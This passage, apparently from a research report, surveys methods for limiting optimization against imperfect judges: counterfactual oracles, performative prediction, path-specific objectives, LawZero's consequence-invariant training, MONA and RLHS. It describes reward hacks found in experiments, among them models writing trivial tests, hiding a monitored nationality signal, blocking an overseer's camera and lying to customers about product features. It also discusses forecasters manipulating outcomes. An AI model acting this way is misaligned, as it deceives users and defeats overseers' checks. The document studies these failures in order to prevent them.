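Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent now maximizes its imperfect objective minus a penalty for departing from the policies that are best without any knowledge. If some of those policies turn out better than others, then however little information the objective contains, optimizing some version of it at a suitable strength does better than $V_0$. The theorem guarantees that a good setting exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

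In practice, engineers apply similar limits by keeping a trained model close to its original version or by stopping training early. Searching fewer proposals has a comparable effect. By the theorem's measure of distance, choosing the best of 10 proposals moves the output 1.4 units away from what the model would ordinarily write, and choosing the best of 1,000 moves it 5.9 units.

In one respect, a judge with a limited model imposes such a limit automatically. If $M$ contains nothing about how a certain bank protects its computers, the search can't favour a plan for its ability to defeat that protection. And if $M$ is wrong about nearly everything, the winning plan will probably fail, much as the untrained robot falls over.

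But a model can predict a molecule's intended effects well without predicting its harms. Suppose a simulator accurately predicts how strongly a molecule binds to its target and how much of it reaches the blood, but doesn't represent the liver. Most random molecules would do little in the body. The search finds molecules that reach the blood in large amounts and act strongly, and some of these will damage the liver without the simulator lowering their scores. The simulator's inability to predict side effects therefore makes the search more dangerous. Its limits would protect patients only if they made it worse at predicting which molecules are potent.

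The system that writes the plans may also have knowledge that the judge lacks. If the system only tries to raise its score, this knowledge helps it fool the judge, and the real effects of its plans are a by-product of seeking a high score. If it has aims of its own, it can choose among plans that look equally good to the judge and submit the one that suits those aims. A weak judge makes this easier because it can distinguish fewer plans.

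The limit is also unlikely to last, because users gain from improving the model. In the example of the 1,000 proposals, reducing the judge's error from 2 to 1 raises the winner's true value from 1.4 to 2.3. A drug company will add the liver to its simulator as soon as it can, and this makes the search less likely to pick a drug that harms the liver. But each improvement also brings $M$ closer to the perfect knowledge that the catastrophe theorem assumes, while $U$ may be as incomplete as before. A company that relied on gaps in its model for safety would have to stop improving the model at some point, and Goldilocks' Law doesn't specify that point.

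## Scoring by what would happen in a hypothetical case

A company can keep an accurate model and still limit what a search optimizes for by changing the situation that the judge considers. The judge then predicts what a plan would do in a situation the designers specify, rather than what it will do when its real owner uses it. This is called *counterfactual scoring*, and the term covers two quite different methods.

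In the simpler method, the judge imagines someone using the work in a fixed standard setting. A pharmacologist might try every drug candidate on the same simulated patient, and an investor might run every business plan through the same simulated town, with a typical owner in charge. The score is $E_{M_0}[U(w) \mid \text{a typical user uses } y]$, where $M_0$ is the same model for every plan. Nothing that happens after delivery can change this score. But the simulated owner reads the plan, so a passage that frightens the owner into following it can raise the score, and it would probably frighten many real owners too.

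The other method is Stuart Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle*, where an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. People read most of its answers, but it is scored only on the occasions when nobody reads the answer. An answer therefore can't raise its score by influencing readers. This matters even for a system that only makes forecasts, because optimizing a forecast for accuracy can mean changing the outcome.

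### Forecasts that change what they predict

Proper scoring rules encourage honest forecasts as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies forecasts that do affect the outcome. In one example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

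Suppose a firm asks an AI for the chance that a product launch will succeed, and publishes the answer. Shops order more of a product they expect to sell, so once the firm publishes a forecast $p$, the launch succeeds with probability, say, $q = 0.2 + 0.7p$. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still right after publication, which means $p = 0.2 + 0.7p$. The only solution is $p = 0.2/0.3$, or about 0.67.

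If a judge scores the forecast by its squared error, the expected penalty is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is. The second measures how uncertain the outcome is, which an ordinary forecaster cannot change. Here, however, the forecast changes $q$.

| Published forecast | Chance of success after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
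| 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The self-consistent forecast has an expected error of 0.22, while publishing 1.0 reduces it to 0.10. A forecast of 1.0 is too high by 0.1, but publishing it makes the launch so likely to succeed that the result is easy to predict. Even publishing 0 gives a lower expected error than the self-consistent forecast, because it makes failure likely. Using a different proper scoring rule doesn't help much. Under the log score, the best-scoring forecast is about 0.96, although the real chance is then 0.87.

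Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule. For each rule, there is some pattern of influence under which the only self-consistent forecast doesn't get the best expected score. If there are just two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a rule can be designed to keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the designer likes. But the stakes then vary enormously. Accuracy might be worth millions of dollars to an expert near a probability of two thirds and only a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced was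 0.10.

Their bank-run example shows that inaccuracy isn't the only danger. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is $p$, the chance of a run becomes

$$p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all self-consistent. Under the squared-error rule, though, announcing that a run is certain has the lowest expected penalty (0.054), and that announcement gives the run a 95 percent chance. The best reassuring forecast, about 3 percent, has an expected penalty of 0.078. A system that only maximized its accuracy score would therefore cause the run, although its objective doesn't include the bank's survival.

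*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) finds a similar incentive in a model that also allows for audits, and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes it. Another remedy is to retrain the forecaster repeatedly. Engineers publish a forecast, record what happens, fit the next forecast as if the results didn't depend on the forecast, and repeat. In the launch example, a first forecast of 0.40 leads to 0.48, then 0.54, then 0.58, and eventually 0.67. Perdomo and colleagues call the end point *performatively stable*, and call the forecast with the lowest expected penalty *performatively optimal*. They prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the penalty function is well behaved and outcomes don't respond too strongly to the forecasts.

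*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that researchers who want low error often look for a stable predictor instead of an optimal one, because a stable one is easier to find and certify. This can work badly, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable predictor has the highest expected error of all. But if we want honest forecasts, the stable predictor is the better target, since the optimal one may achieve its low error through manipulation.

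A stable forecast can still be harmful. A forecast of a 90 percent chance of a bank run is stable, and a history of such forecasts would look well calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape outcomes while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true results, so a good track record can't show that a forecaster had no influence.

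### Scoring only the answers that nobody read

The counterfactual oracle removes the influence from every case that counts towards the score. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe the procedure for a question about some measurable quantity $F$, such as a share price in three months:

1. The operators ask the question, and the oracle produces an answer $o$ that nobody sees yet.
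2. A random event decides whether to erase the answer. The probability of erasure is small.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do the operators read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits to learn the value of $F$ and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule $S(F, o)$.

The reward is therefore

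$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The answer can't affect $F$ in the cases that carry a reward, so the best answer is $E[F \mid \text{erasure}]$, the expected value of $F$ if nobody reads the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about the oracle's abilities, including that some answer would persuade its operators to release it. Such an answer earns nothing, because people read it only after the oracle has received its zero. The argument does require that the oracle can't tamper with the automatic scoring system.

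Suppose the launch would succeed with probability 0.4 if nobody read a forecast. The counterfactual oracle outputs 0.4, which is correct for that hypothetical case, but the firm publishes the forecast and this raises the probability to 0.48. The forecast's expected squared error on the real launch is 0.26, which is higher than that of either the self-consistent forecast or the manipulative forecast of 1.0.

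Armstrong and O'Rourke observed the same gap when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the prediction, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero when the prediction was erased before anyone read it, but not when people saw it, because even a perfect prediction of what the company would otherwise have made was then too low by 30 percent of that amount.

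For some questions, this gap makes the answer useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that prove false because people act on them. An oracle can answer "What would go wrong if nobody warned us?" without predicting whether a warning will succeed.

The procedure also has drawbacks. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the operators must ask about a hundred questions to get one scored example, and they lose that answer. They also can't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because if the first oracle could foresee that they would, its best answer would describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's reply. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in a "planning world", a model that the system uses to choose its answer. No real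 answers are lost, but the result depends on the model, as it does in the standard-setting method.

A forecast can also be conditional on how people respond. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example in which policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak is above one half. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens, so every unconditional forecast is wrong. But a forecaster can be right by predicting an outbreak if there is no distancing and no outbreak if there is. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the policy, and nothing else influences both the policy and the outcome.

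The conditional form gives the question a correct answer, but ordinary scoring rules may still fail to elicit it because the expert's report can influence the choice of policy, as in the earlier wind energy example. Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions. One combines payment in the decision maker's utility with a suitably scaled accuracy score. The other scores an estimate of the distance between the forecast and the probabilities that it produces. For the launch, the second solution keeps the term $(p-q)^2$ and drops $q(1-q)$, so making the result more predictable no longer improves the score. However, an unbiased estimate of $(p-q)^2$ requires at least two independent launches under the same forecast, and most firms launch a product only once.

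### Control incentives and excluded routes

The same reasoning applies to systems that take actions. A *causal influence diagram* is a graph with different kinds of node for the agent's decisions, its score and everything else, and arrows showing what influences what. For the launch, one path runs from the forecast through the shops' confidence and the result to the score. Another arrow runs directly from the forecast to the score, because the judge compares the forecast with the result.

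Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*. Take an agent that follows a best policy $\pi^*$ and has the information $i$ when it decides. It has a control incentive over a variable $X$ if, for some alternative action $a$,

$$E_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_a} \mid i\,] \neq E_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid i\,].$$

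$\mathcal{U}$ is the total score, and $\mathcal{U}_{X_a}$ is what the score would be if $X$ alone took the value that action $a$ would have given it. If there are several best policies, the condition must hold for all of them. In the launch example, the best forecast under squared error is 1.0, with an expected penalty of 0.10. If the forecast stayed at 1.0 but the shops were only as confident as a forecast of 0.4 would make them, the expected penalty would be 0.52. The forecaster therefore has a control incentive over the shops' confidence.

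A diagram allows a control incentive over $X$ exactly when a route along the arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the score. The counterfactual oracle has no such route through its readers, because an erasure removes the arrow from the forecast to them.

A *path-specific objective* removes only the routes that the designer has chosen. Farquhar and colleagues divide the agent's surroundings into ordinary parts, where influence is acceptable, and "delicate" parts, such as a person's political beliefs, where good and bad are hard to specify and deliberate influence could easily do harm. The designer calculates the score as if the delicate parts had developed as they would under some default behaviour, whatever the agent actually does. The agent can still observe and respond to the delicate parts, but it cannot raise its score by changing them.

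In the first experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point and a short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route. An agent with the path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay where they are, so it treats the short route as worth nothing and takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short route because it is now clear.

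The second experiment simulated a system that recommends articles to 10 types of user. By assumption, users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. An ordinary recommender gradually made users' tastes more predictable. When Farquhar and colleagues excluded the route through users' preferences, those preferences drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The preferences still drifted, though, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat.

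Removing an incentive to influence something doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave it alone. The method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove stability. The score is also hard to estimate, because experiments alone can't separate the influences that travel by different routes when effects are more than one step ahead. The designer then needs a simulator or extra assumptions, so errors in the judge's model matter here as well.

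### LawZero's consequence-invariant training

The Scientist AI comes from LawZero, the research organization where Bengio and several co-authors work. Its consequence-invariant training removes every route by which the system's answers could affect its training signal. Bengio and colleagues forbid the training objective, the rule that updates the system, and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep from favouring a version because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. Because the ban includes predicted consequences, engineers cannot train the predictor on a judge's forecast of what its answers would do. They may record the consequences later and add them to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary facts to explain.

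The system can still predict consequences, because each training question specifies the answer whose effects it must predict. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, describe questions of the form "what would be the probability of event Y if you were to output q". For the launch, the correct reply is 0.48 if the published forecast is 0.4 and 0.9 if it is 1.0. Publishing 1.0 makes the result easier to predict, but the system gets no credit for this because the number came from the question. Bengio and colleagues add that no training signal may pass back through the hypothetical answer to the predictor.

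The system still has to publish something. A separate program, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, looks for a forecast $q$ that the predictor would still endorse after its release:

$$q = Q(\text{event} \mid do(\text{publish } q)).$$

$Q$ is the predictor's probability, and "do" means the program sets the published value instead of treating it as evidence. For the launch, the only solution is 0.67. If there is no solution, the program can choose the forecast with the smallest mismatch. In the Covid example, that forecast is one half, which is still wrong by one half.

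For the bank, the program has to choose between 10, 60 and 90 percent. Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of harm, which here is 10 percent. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the forecast that commits the least about the future. If this means the most uncertain forecast, the program would publish 60 percent, and the bank would be six times as likely to suffer a run as with the 10 percent forecast. Moving the choice into outside code lets people read the rule and argue about it, but doesn't make the choice neutral.

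The scaffold also decides whether to release an answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that the steps would work, and then a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would cause serious harm. The scaffold compares that risk with the risk of withholding the answer, and withholds it. So the complete system selects its outputs partly for their effects, and LawZero's claim of neutrality applies only to the predictor.

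Bengio and colleagues also define the invariance mathematically. Training is consequence-invariant if it proceeds the same way when future events are relabelled. The relabelling must leave the past unchanged and swap only possibilities that the system's initial beliefs treat alike. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and published forecasts shift the odds. A predictor that respects the mirror symmetry between up and down can't steer the number to 5 from every starting point, because any pull towards 5 comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the other side of zero. It could still steer the number to 0, which the symmetry leaves unchanged. The protection against steering therefore depends on how many such symmetries exist, which Bengio and colleagues haven't analysed.

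One objection is that a capable system trained to reduce its errors might learn to make the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that this would not improve its score, because the training data are already fixed. The reply is convincing for a single training run, but over several runs it depends on the developer following the rules. These forbid keeping the version whose forecasts turned out best or pleased the most customers, which a company would normally do.

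Another objection is that harmful aims could arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues answer that causing a serious disaster would take many coordinated errors, which random variation is very unlikely to produce. In an example meant only as an illustration, a predictor checks the safety of a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm would require it to miss the danger 100 times for each of 100 users. If each miss had an independent 1 percent chance, the chance of missing every time would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. Their theorem doesn't assume independence, but this tiny probability depends mostly on it. If a neural network misjudges one kind of conversation, it will probably misjudge thousands of similar ones for the same reason. The theorem bounds the probability of a dangerous predictor by multiplying the share of predictors at a given level of error that are dangerous before training by the factor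 by which training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that the product is small, but they haven't established this for any specific scenario.

It is also unclear how well the predictor would answer its hypothetical questions, because a fixed dataset contains few records of what happened when this system published a particular number. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such hypothetical questions accurately is still an open problem.

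### What happens to a business plan

A forecast can be useful without affecting the event it predicts, but a business plan is useful only if somebody reads it and acts on it. Suppose a firm's owner has three plans, and the firm earns nothing from a plan the owner doesn't follow. Plan A is sound and modest. Plan B exaggerates its prospects, which makes the owner more likely to follow it. Plan C includes a bribe to a planning official. The chance that the owner follows the plan is 50 percent for A, 90 percent for B and 50 percent for C. The table gives each plan's expected profit in millions of dollars, using invented figures.

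| What the judge calculates | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit after the owner reads the plan | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.65 | B |
| Profit if the owner follows the plan | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.30 | C |
| The same, but the official decides as if there were no bribe | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | A |
| Profit if nobody reads the plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Scoring the plan in a standard setting with a typical owner gives much the same result as the first row. It removes any advantage from exploiting this owner's particular weaknesses, but the search still favours whatever persuades owners in general. Scoring by profit if the owner follows the plan removes the reward for persuasion, but it brings in the problem from the previous section, because a plan that uses the bribe now scores highest.

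A path-specific objective can also remove the bribe's advantage, if the designer anticipates that a plan might influence the official. It can't exclude every path through people, because a plan can only affect profits through people. The designer has to decide which human reactions are legitimate parts of the plan's success (a customer likes the product) and which are not (an official takes money). That decision is a judgment about good and bad consequences, and the search still optimizes for effects along all the remaining paths.

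The counterfactual oracle can't compare the plans if "unread" means that nobody carries them out. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly point out that an oracle can learn to predict whether a medical treatment will work only if doctors still test the treatment when the oracle's answer is erased. A firm could likewise commit to carrying out a plan that somebody else wrote, whether or not anyone reads the oracle's forecast. The oracle would then judge the plan without any incentive to influence its success. But if the firm asks for forecasts of a million plans and adopts the one with the highest forecast, the firm's own selection procedure is optimizing for effects.

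For questions that need a recommendation, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a different design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe. For example, a funder could fund both the research project the oracle picks and a random one from the list, then reward the oracle by how much better its choice turned out. This rewards the oracle for actual results, so safety depends on the list, which would have to leave out plan C.

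With LawZero's design, the predictor could supply the numbers for any row of the table, and they wouldn't depend on which plan the owner preferred. The outside code chooses the row and picks the winner. If that code picks the plan that would make the most profit if the owner followed it, it picks the bribe, unless the designers have listed bribery among the harms to avoid. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees don't prevent people from using the predictor as part of an agent.

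Fornasiere and colleagues have a separate generator write the plans, and argue that it needn't meet the same standard of neutrality because the predictor checks what it produces. But if engineers train the generator to write plans that the predictor rates as profitable, they are again scoring plans by their predicted effects, and the generator may learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

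## Training experiments on foresight and simulated results

Two research teams have run experiments training language models on predicted or simulated effects, and their advice seems to conflict. A team at Google DeepMind recommends that an overseer reward each step of an AI's work for how useful it looks, without checking the outcome. A team at Princeton found that chatbots gave far more honest shopping advice when raters first saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase.

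### Rewarding each step for how useful it looks

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows it. At step $i$ of a task with $T$ steps, training favours the action that maximizes

$$r(s_i,a_i) + E\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right].$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $a_i$ is the action, $r$ is the reward for one step, and $\gamma$ is a number no greater than 1 that discounts later rewards. Because the rewards are summed, training can find early steps that make later rewards easier to get. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, once made a move that baffled top players during the game but that they later recognised as brilliant. But if the reward is a poor measure of what people want, training can also find a *multi-step reward hack*, an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together to earn its high reward.

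Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace the sum with an overseer's opinion. Their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", favours the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

The first term is the ordinary reward for that step. The second is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Overseers may base this estimate on a handwritten formula, human ratings, an AI rater or a research project, but not on what happened after the agent acted. The method resembles Christiano's approval-directed agents but adds a formal objective that engineers can train on.

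In this report's terms, MONA scores each step by its predicted effects, and the judge's model is the overseer's beliefs. All the long-term planning that training rewards comes from those beliefs. If $r^A$ equals the future reward that an ideal agent would collect, MONA finds the best possible policy. If it equals the future reward that a particular expert would collect, the trained agent does at least as well as that expert. But training won't reinforce a move like AlphaGo's unless the overseer can see its merit in advance.

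By Theorem 3.1 of the paper, a MONA agent choosing $a_i$ has a control incentive, the reason to influence something defined earlier, over $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$, but not over the later situations $s_{i+1}, \dots, s_T$ or rewards $r_{i+1}, \dots, r_T$. An agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has one over every situation and reward from step $i$ onwards. The two differ because MONA does not count later rewards towards the present action.

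The agent still has an incentive to influence $r_i^A$, the overseer's opinion, so it can gain by making a single step look better than it is, for instance by flattering a human rater. The theorem also concerns incentives and doesn't guarantee behaviour, since an agent might carry out the first half of a hack by accident. Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a short planning horizon rules out any class of hacks. They give a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

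### Programs, loans and a camera

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program that had to pass those tests. A fixed copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem the tests covered. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training.

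After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used an already sorted list, and the program returned its input unchanged. Such programs passed the model's own tests but did badly on good tests the researchers held back. Under MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on the held-back ones, and its program for the sorting problem sorted the list.

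The reward for the tests has a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. Suppose that thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9 for correctness, and that the program would pass 60 percent of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones (these figures are invented). Ordinary training gives thorough tests a total of $0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69$ and trivial tests $0.09 + 1 = 1.09$, so it favours trivial tests. MONA counts only the 0.09 that either kind earns for correctness, so it favours neither. It therefore removed the penalty for writing thorough tests but didn't teach the model to write them.

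In the second experiment, the model summarized a fictional loan application, then accepted or rejected the application after reading only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's cash flow in 70 percent of cases and nationality in every case. The model earned 1 for a "correct" decision and −1 for any other, so a model that used only cash flow could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

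The ordinarily trained model scored above 0.4, although the monitor almost never penalized it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its reward fell sharply, which showed that nationality affected its decisions. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect it.

In the third experiment, an agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. It could instead block the camera with a box and push in both boxes for double the reward. With a planning horizon of one step and perfect approval, the agent pushed in one box, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well. Even with a lot of noise, though, it performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera.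 In another test, MONA trained an agent that initially always blocked the camera to stop doing so.

Farquhar and colleagues also report an experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it. The agents tried colluding but never settled into it under either method, so the experiment couldn't test whether MONA prevents collusion.

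The successful experiments provide less evidence about foresight than the method's name suggests. In both language tasks, the judge of the first step checked the text for a property, either correct tests or mentions of nationality, and didn't have to predict later results. Only the grid world used an estimate of future usefulness, which the researchers calculated from an agent that already did the task properly. The experiments are good evidence that cutting off later rewards prevents these hacks, but they don't test whether people can forecast which steps of a difficult project will help.

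### When approval came from a simulated decision

An overseer who finds it hard to forecast a step's usefulness might try the step out instead. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. They kept MONA's short horizon, so the model's summaries earned no reward from its own later decisions. To score approval, they gave each summary to a separate language model whose weights were frozen. If that model's decision matched the label, the summary received a high approval score.

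The model quickly learned to write summaries that made the frozen decision-maker's choices depend on nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the decisions changed too. Training on approval from a model that rated the summaries directly had not caused this. With the short horizon, training no longer rewarded the model for cooperating with its later self, but it still rewarded the model for influencing the decision-maker, whose decision set the score.

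A separate analysis of ordinary training helps explain how easily this happened. The researchers gave the trained model's summaries to an untrained decision-maker. Early in training, it did not do much worse than the trained model, so the first version of the hack did not depend on a trained decision-maker. Later in training, the summaries and the decisions became better adapted to each other.

This is a working example of the fixed standard setting from the previous section, with the frozen decision-maker replacing the simulated owner. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on what the step leads to. They rank six ways of forming approval from safest to least safe.

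| How the overseer forms the approval | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help if the overseer finished the task | Useful steps that the overseer couldn't build on earn nothing |
| Predicts whether the step will help if the agent continues | A single step can look better than it is |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
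| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The step may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| Lets the AI finish the task in reality and uses the result | The method has become ordinary reinforcement learning |

### An overseer that learned from examples

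In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used the grid world to study where approval comes from. The original results relied on an exact calculation of each step's value. Heath instead trained simple statistical classifiers to predict whether a step would lead to the intended behaviour or to the hack, and used the difference between the two probabilities as the approval.

| Training | Intended behaviour | Blocked the camera |
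|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with exact approval | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 11.9% | 0.0% |

The agent with learned approval never blocked the camera, but it also failed to do the job in about 88 percent of episodes. An agent that fails this often has little chance to cheat, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath makes the same point and calls the result under-optimization.

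The comparison between 11.9 and 99.9 percent is also not a fair test of learned approval. The first two rows come from the original team's released data, from runs of about a million training steps. Heath's best run had 1,536 steps, about 0.15 percent as many, and Heath ran most configurations only once. With more training, the agent might have learned the task or rediscovered the hack. Heath left approval based on simulated outcomes, the kind that had failed in the loan task, for later work.

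### Showing raters the simulated results

The Princeton team started from a problem that MONA leaves open, which is that a single answer can look better than it is. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and training favours the ones they prefer. If a chatbot recommends a television, the customer usually rates the advice before the television arrives, so the rating is a forecast based mostly on information from the chatbot.

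Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express this as a difference between two values. Let $s$ be the true state of the world, such as the features of each television, and let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. $EU(s,z)$ is how well things can be expected to go for that customer in that world. The *foresight value* and the *hindsight value* are

$$\overrightarrow{V} = E_{s \sim b^H(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s,z)\right] \quad \text{and} \quad \overleftarrow{V} = E_{s \sim P^W}\left[EU(s,z)\right].$$

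The foresight value averages over the customer's current beliefs about the world, $b^H$, which the chatbot can change by lying. The hindsight value averages over the probabilities a separate simulator assigns, $P^W$. Engineers can keep the conversation out of the simulator's instructions, and lying doesn't affect $P^W$.

Liang and colleagues measured how well customers did by giving each visit a "true utility". It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the customer buys something that lacks a required feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price the customer paid, so buying the cheapest suitable item scores 1.

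Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. If the chatbot falsely claims that the cheapest set has 8K resolution, the customer becomes, say, 95 percent sure and buys it. The foresight value is $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 0.9$, and the hindsight value is −1. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer leaves without buying and both values are 0. Training therefore favours the lie if it uses foresight values and the truth if it uses hindsight values.

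Each simulated shop offered three items from one of ten categories. Only the chatbot could see a table of eight features for each item, some marked as unspecified. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models from Meta, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and simulated what happened after the purchase. For each task, the team collected 11,000 comparisons in which the simulated customer judged which of two shops had served it better. Under "partial hindsight", the customer learned whether the item it had bought met its requirement before judging.

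The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task. PPO trains a model on new answers as it produces them, and DPO trains it on a fixed set of comparisons. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Customer's rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, ratings after simulated results | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, results simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
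| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, ratings after simulated results | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Customers were almost perfectly satisfied with chatbots trained on immediate ratings, but they ended up worse off than if they had bought nothing, which scores 0. These chatbots had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When chatbots were trained on simulated results instead, customers ended up slightly better off than if they had bought nothing. The pattern also held for restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Chatbots trained with hindsight in the shopping task also did better on general tests of truthfulness than those trained on immediate ratings.

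The team then tested Llama-3-8B chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person got one of ten shopping tasks, asked a chatbot a few standard questions, and rated it before and after learning whether the purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
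| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the result, so their immediate ratings failed as a measure even though they were trying to give honest opinions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion theoretically. Even assuming unlimited ratings and perfect optimization, it traces sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to the raters' preferences. If that is right, collecting more ratings of the same kind won't remove the sycophancy.

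With partial hindsight, the simulated customer learns only about the item it bought, so it can't mark the chatbot down for hiding a cheaper one. In one test, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at \$950 and \$770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the \$950 model, and the customer bought it. The team's formula gives this purchase a fairly high utility of $770/950$, or 0.81, although the customer overpaid by \$180. The team also tried "oracle hindsight", which gives the customer the full information.

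Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator is safe from distortion, because the chatbot's words can't affect the simulator's errors. This is true within each conversation, and the small loss from using the chatbot's own model as the simulator is encouraging. But training can still exploit errors the simulator had from the start, as it can with any judge's model.

### Training on a simulated audience

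Training can also use simulated customers to reward a model for making a sale. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people played by GPT-4o mini chose between them. One method trained the model on the winning messages, and a second also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

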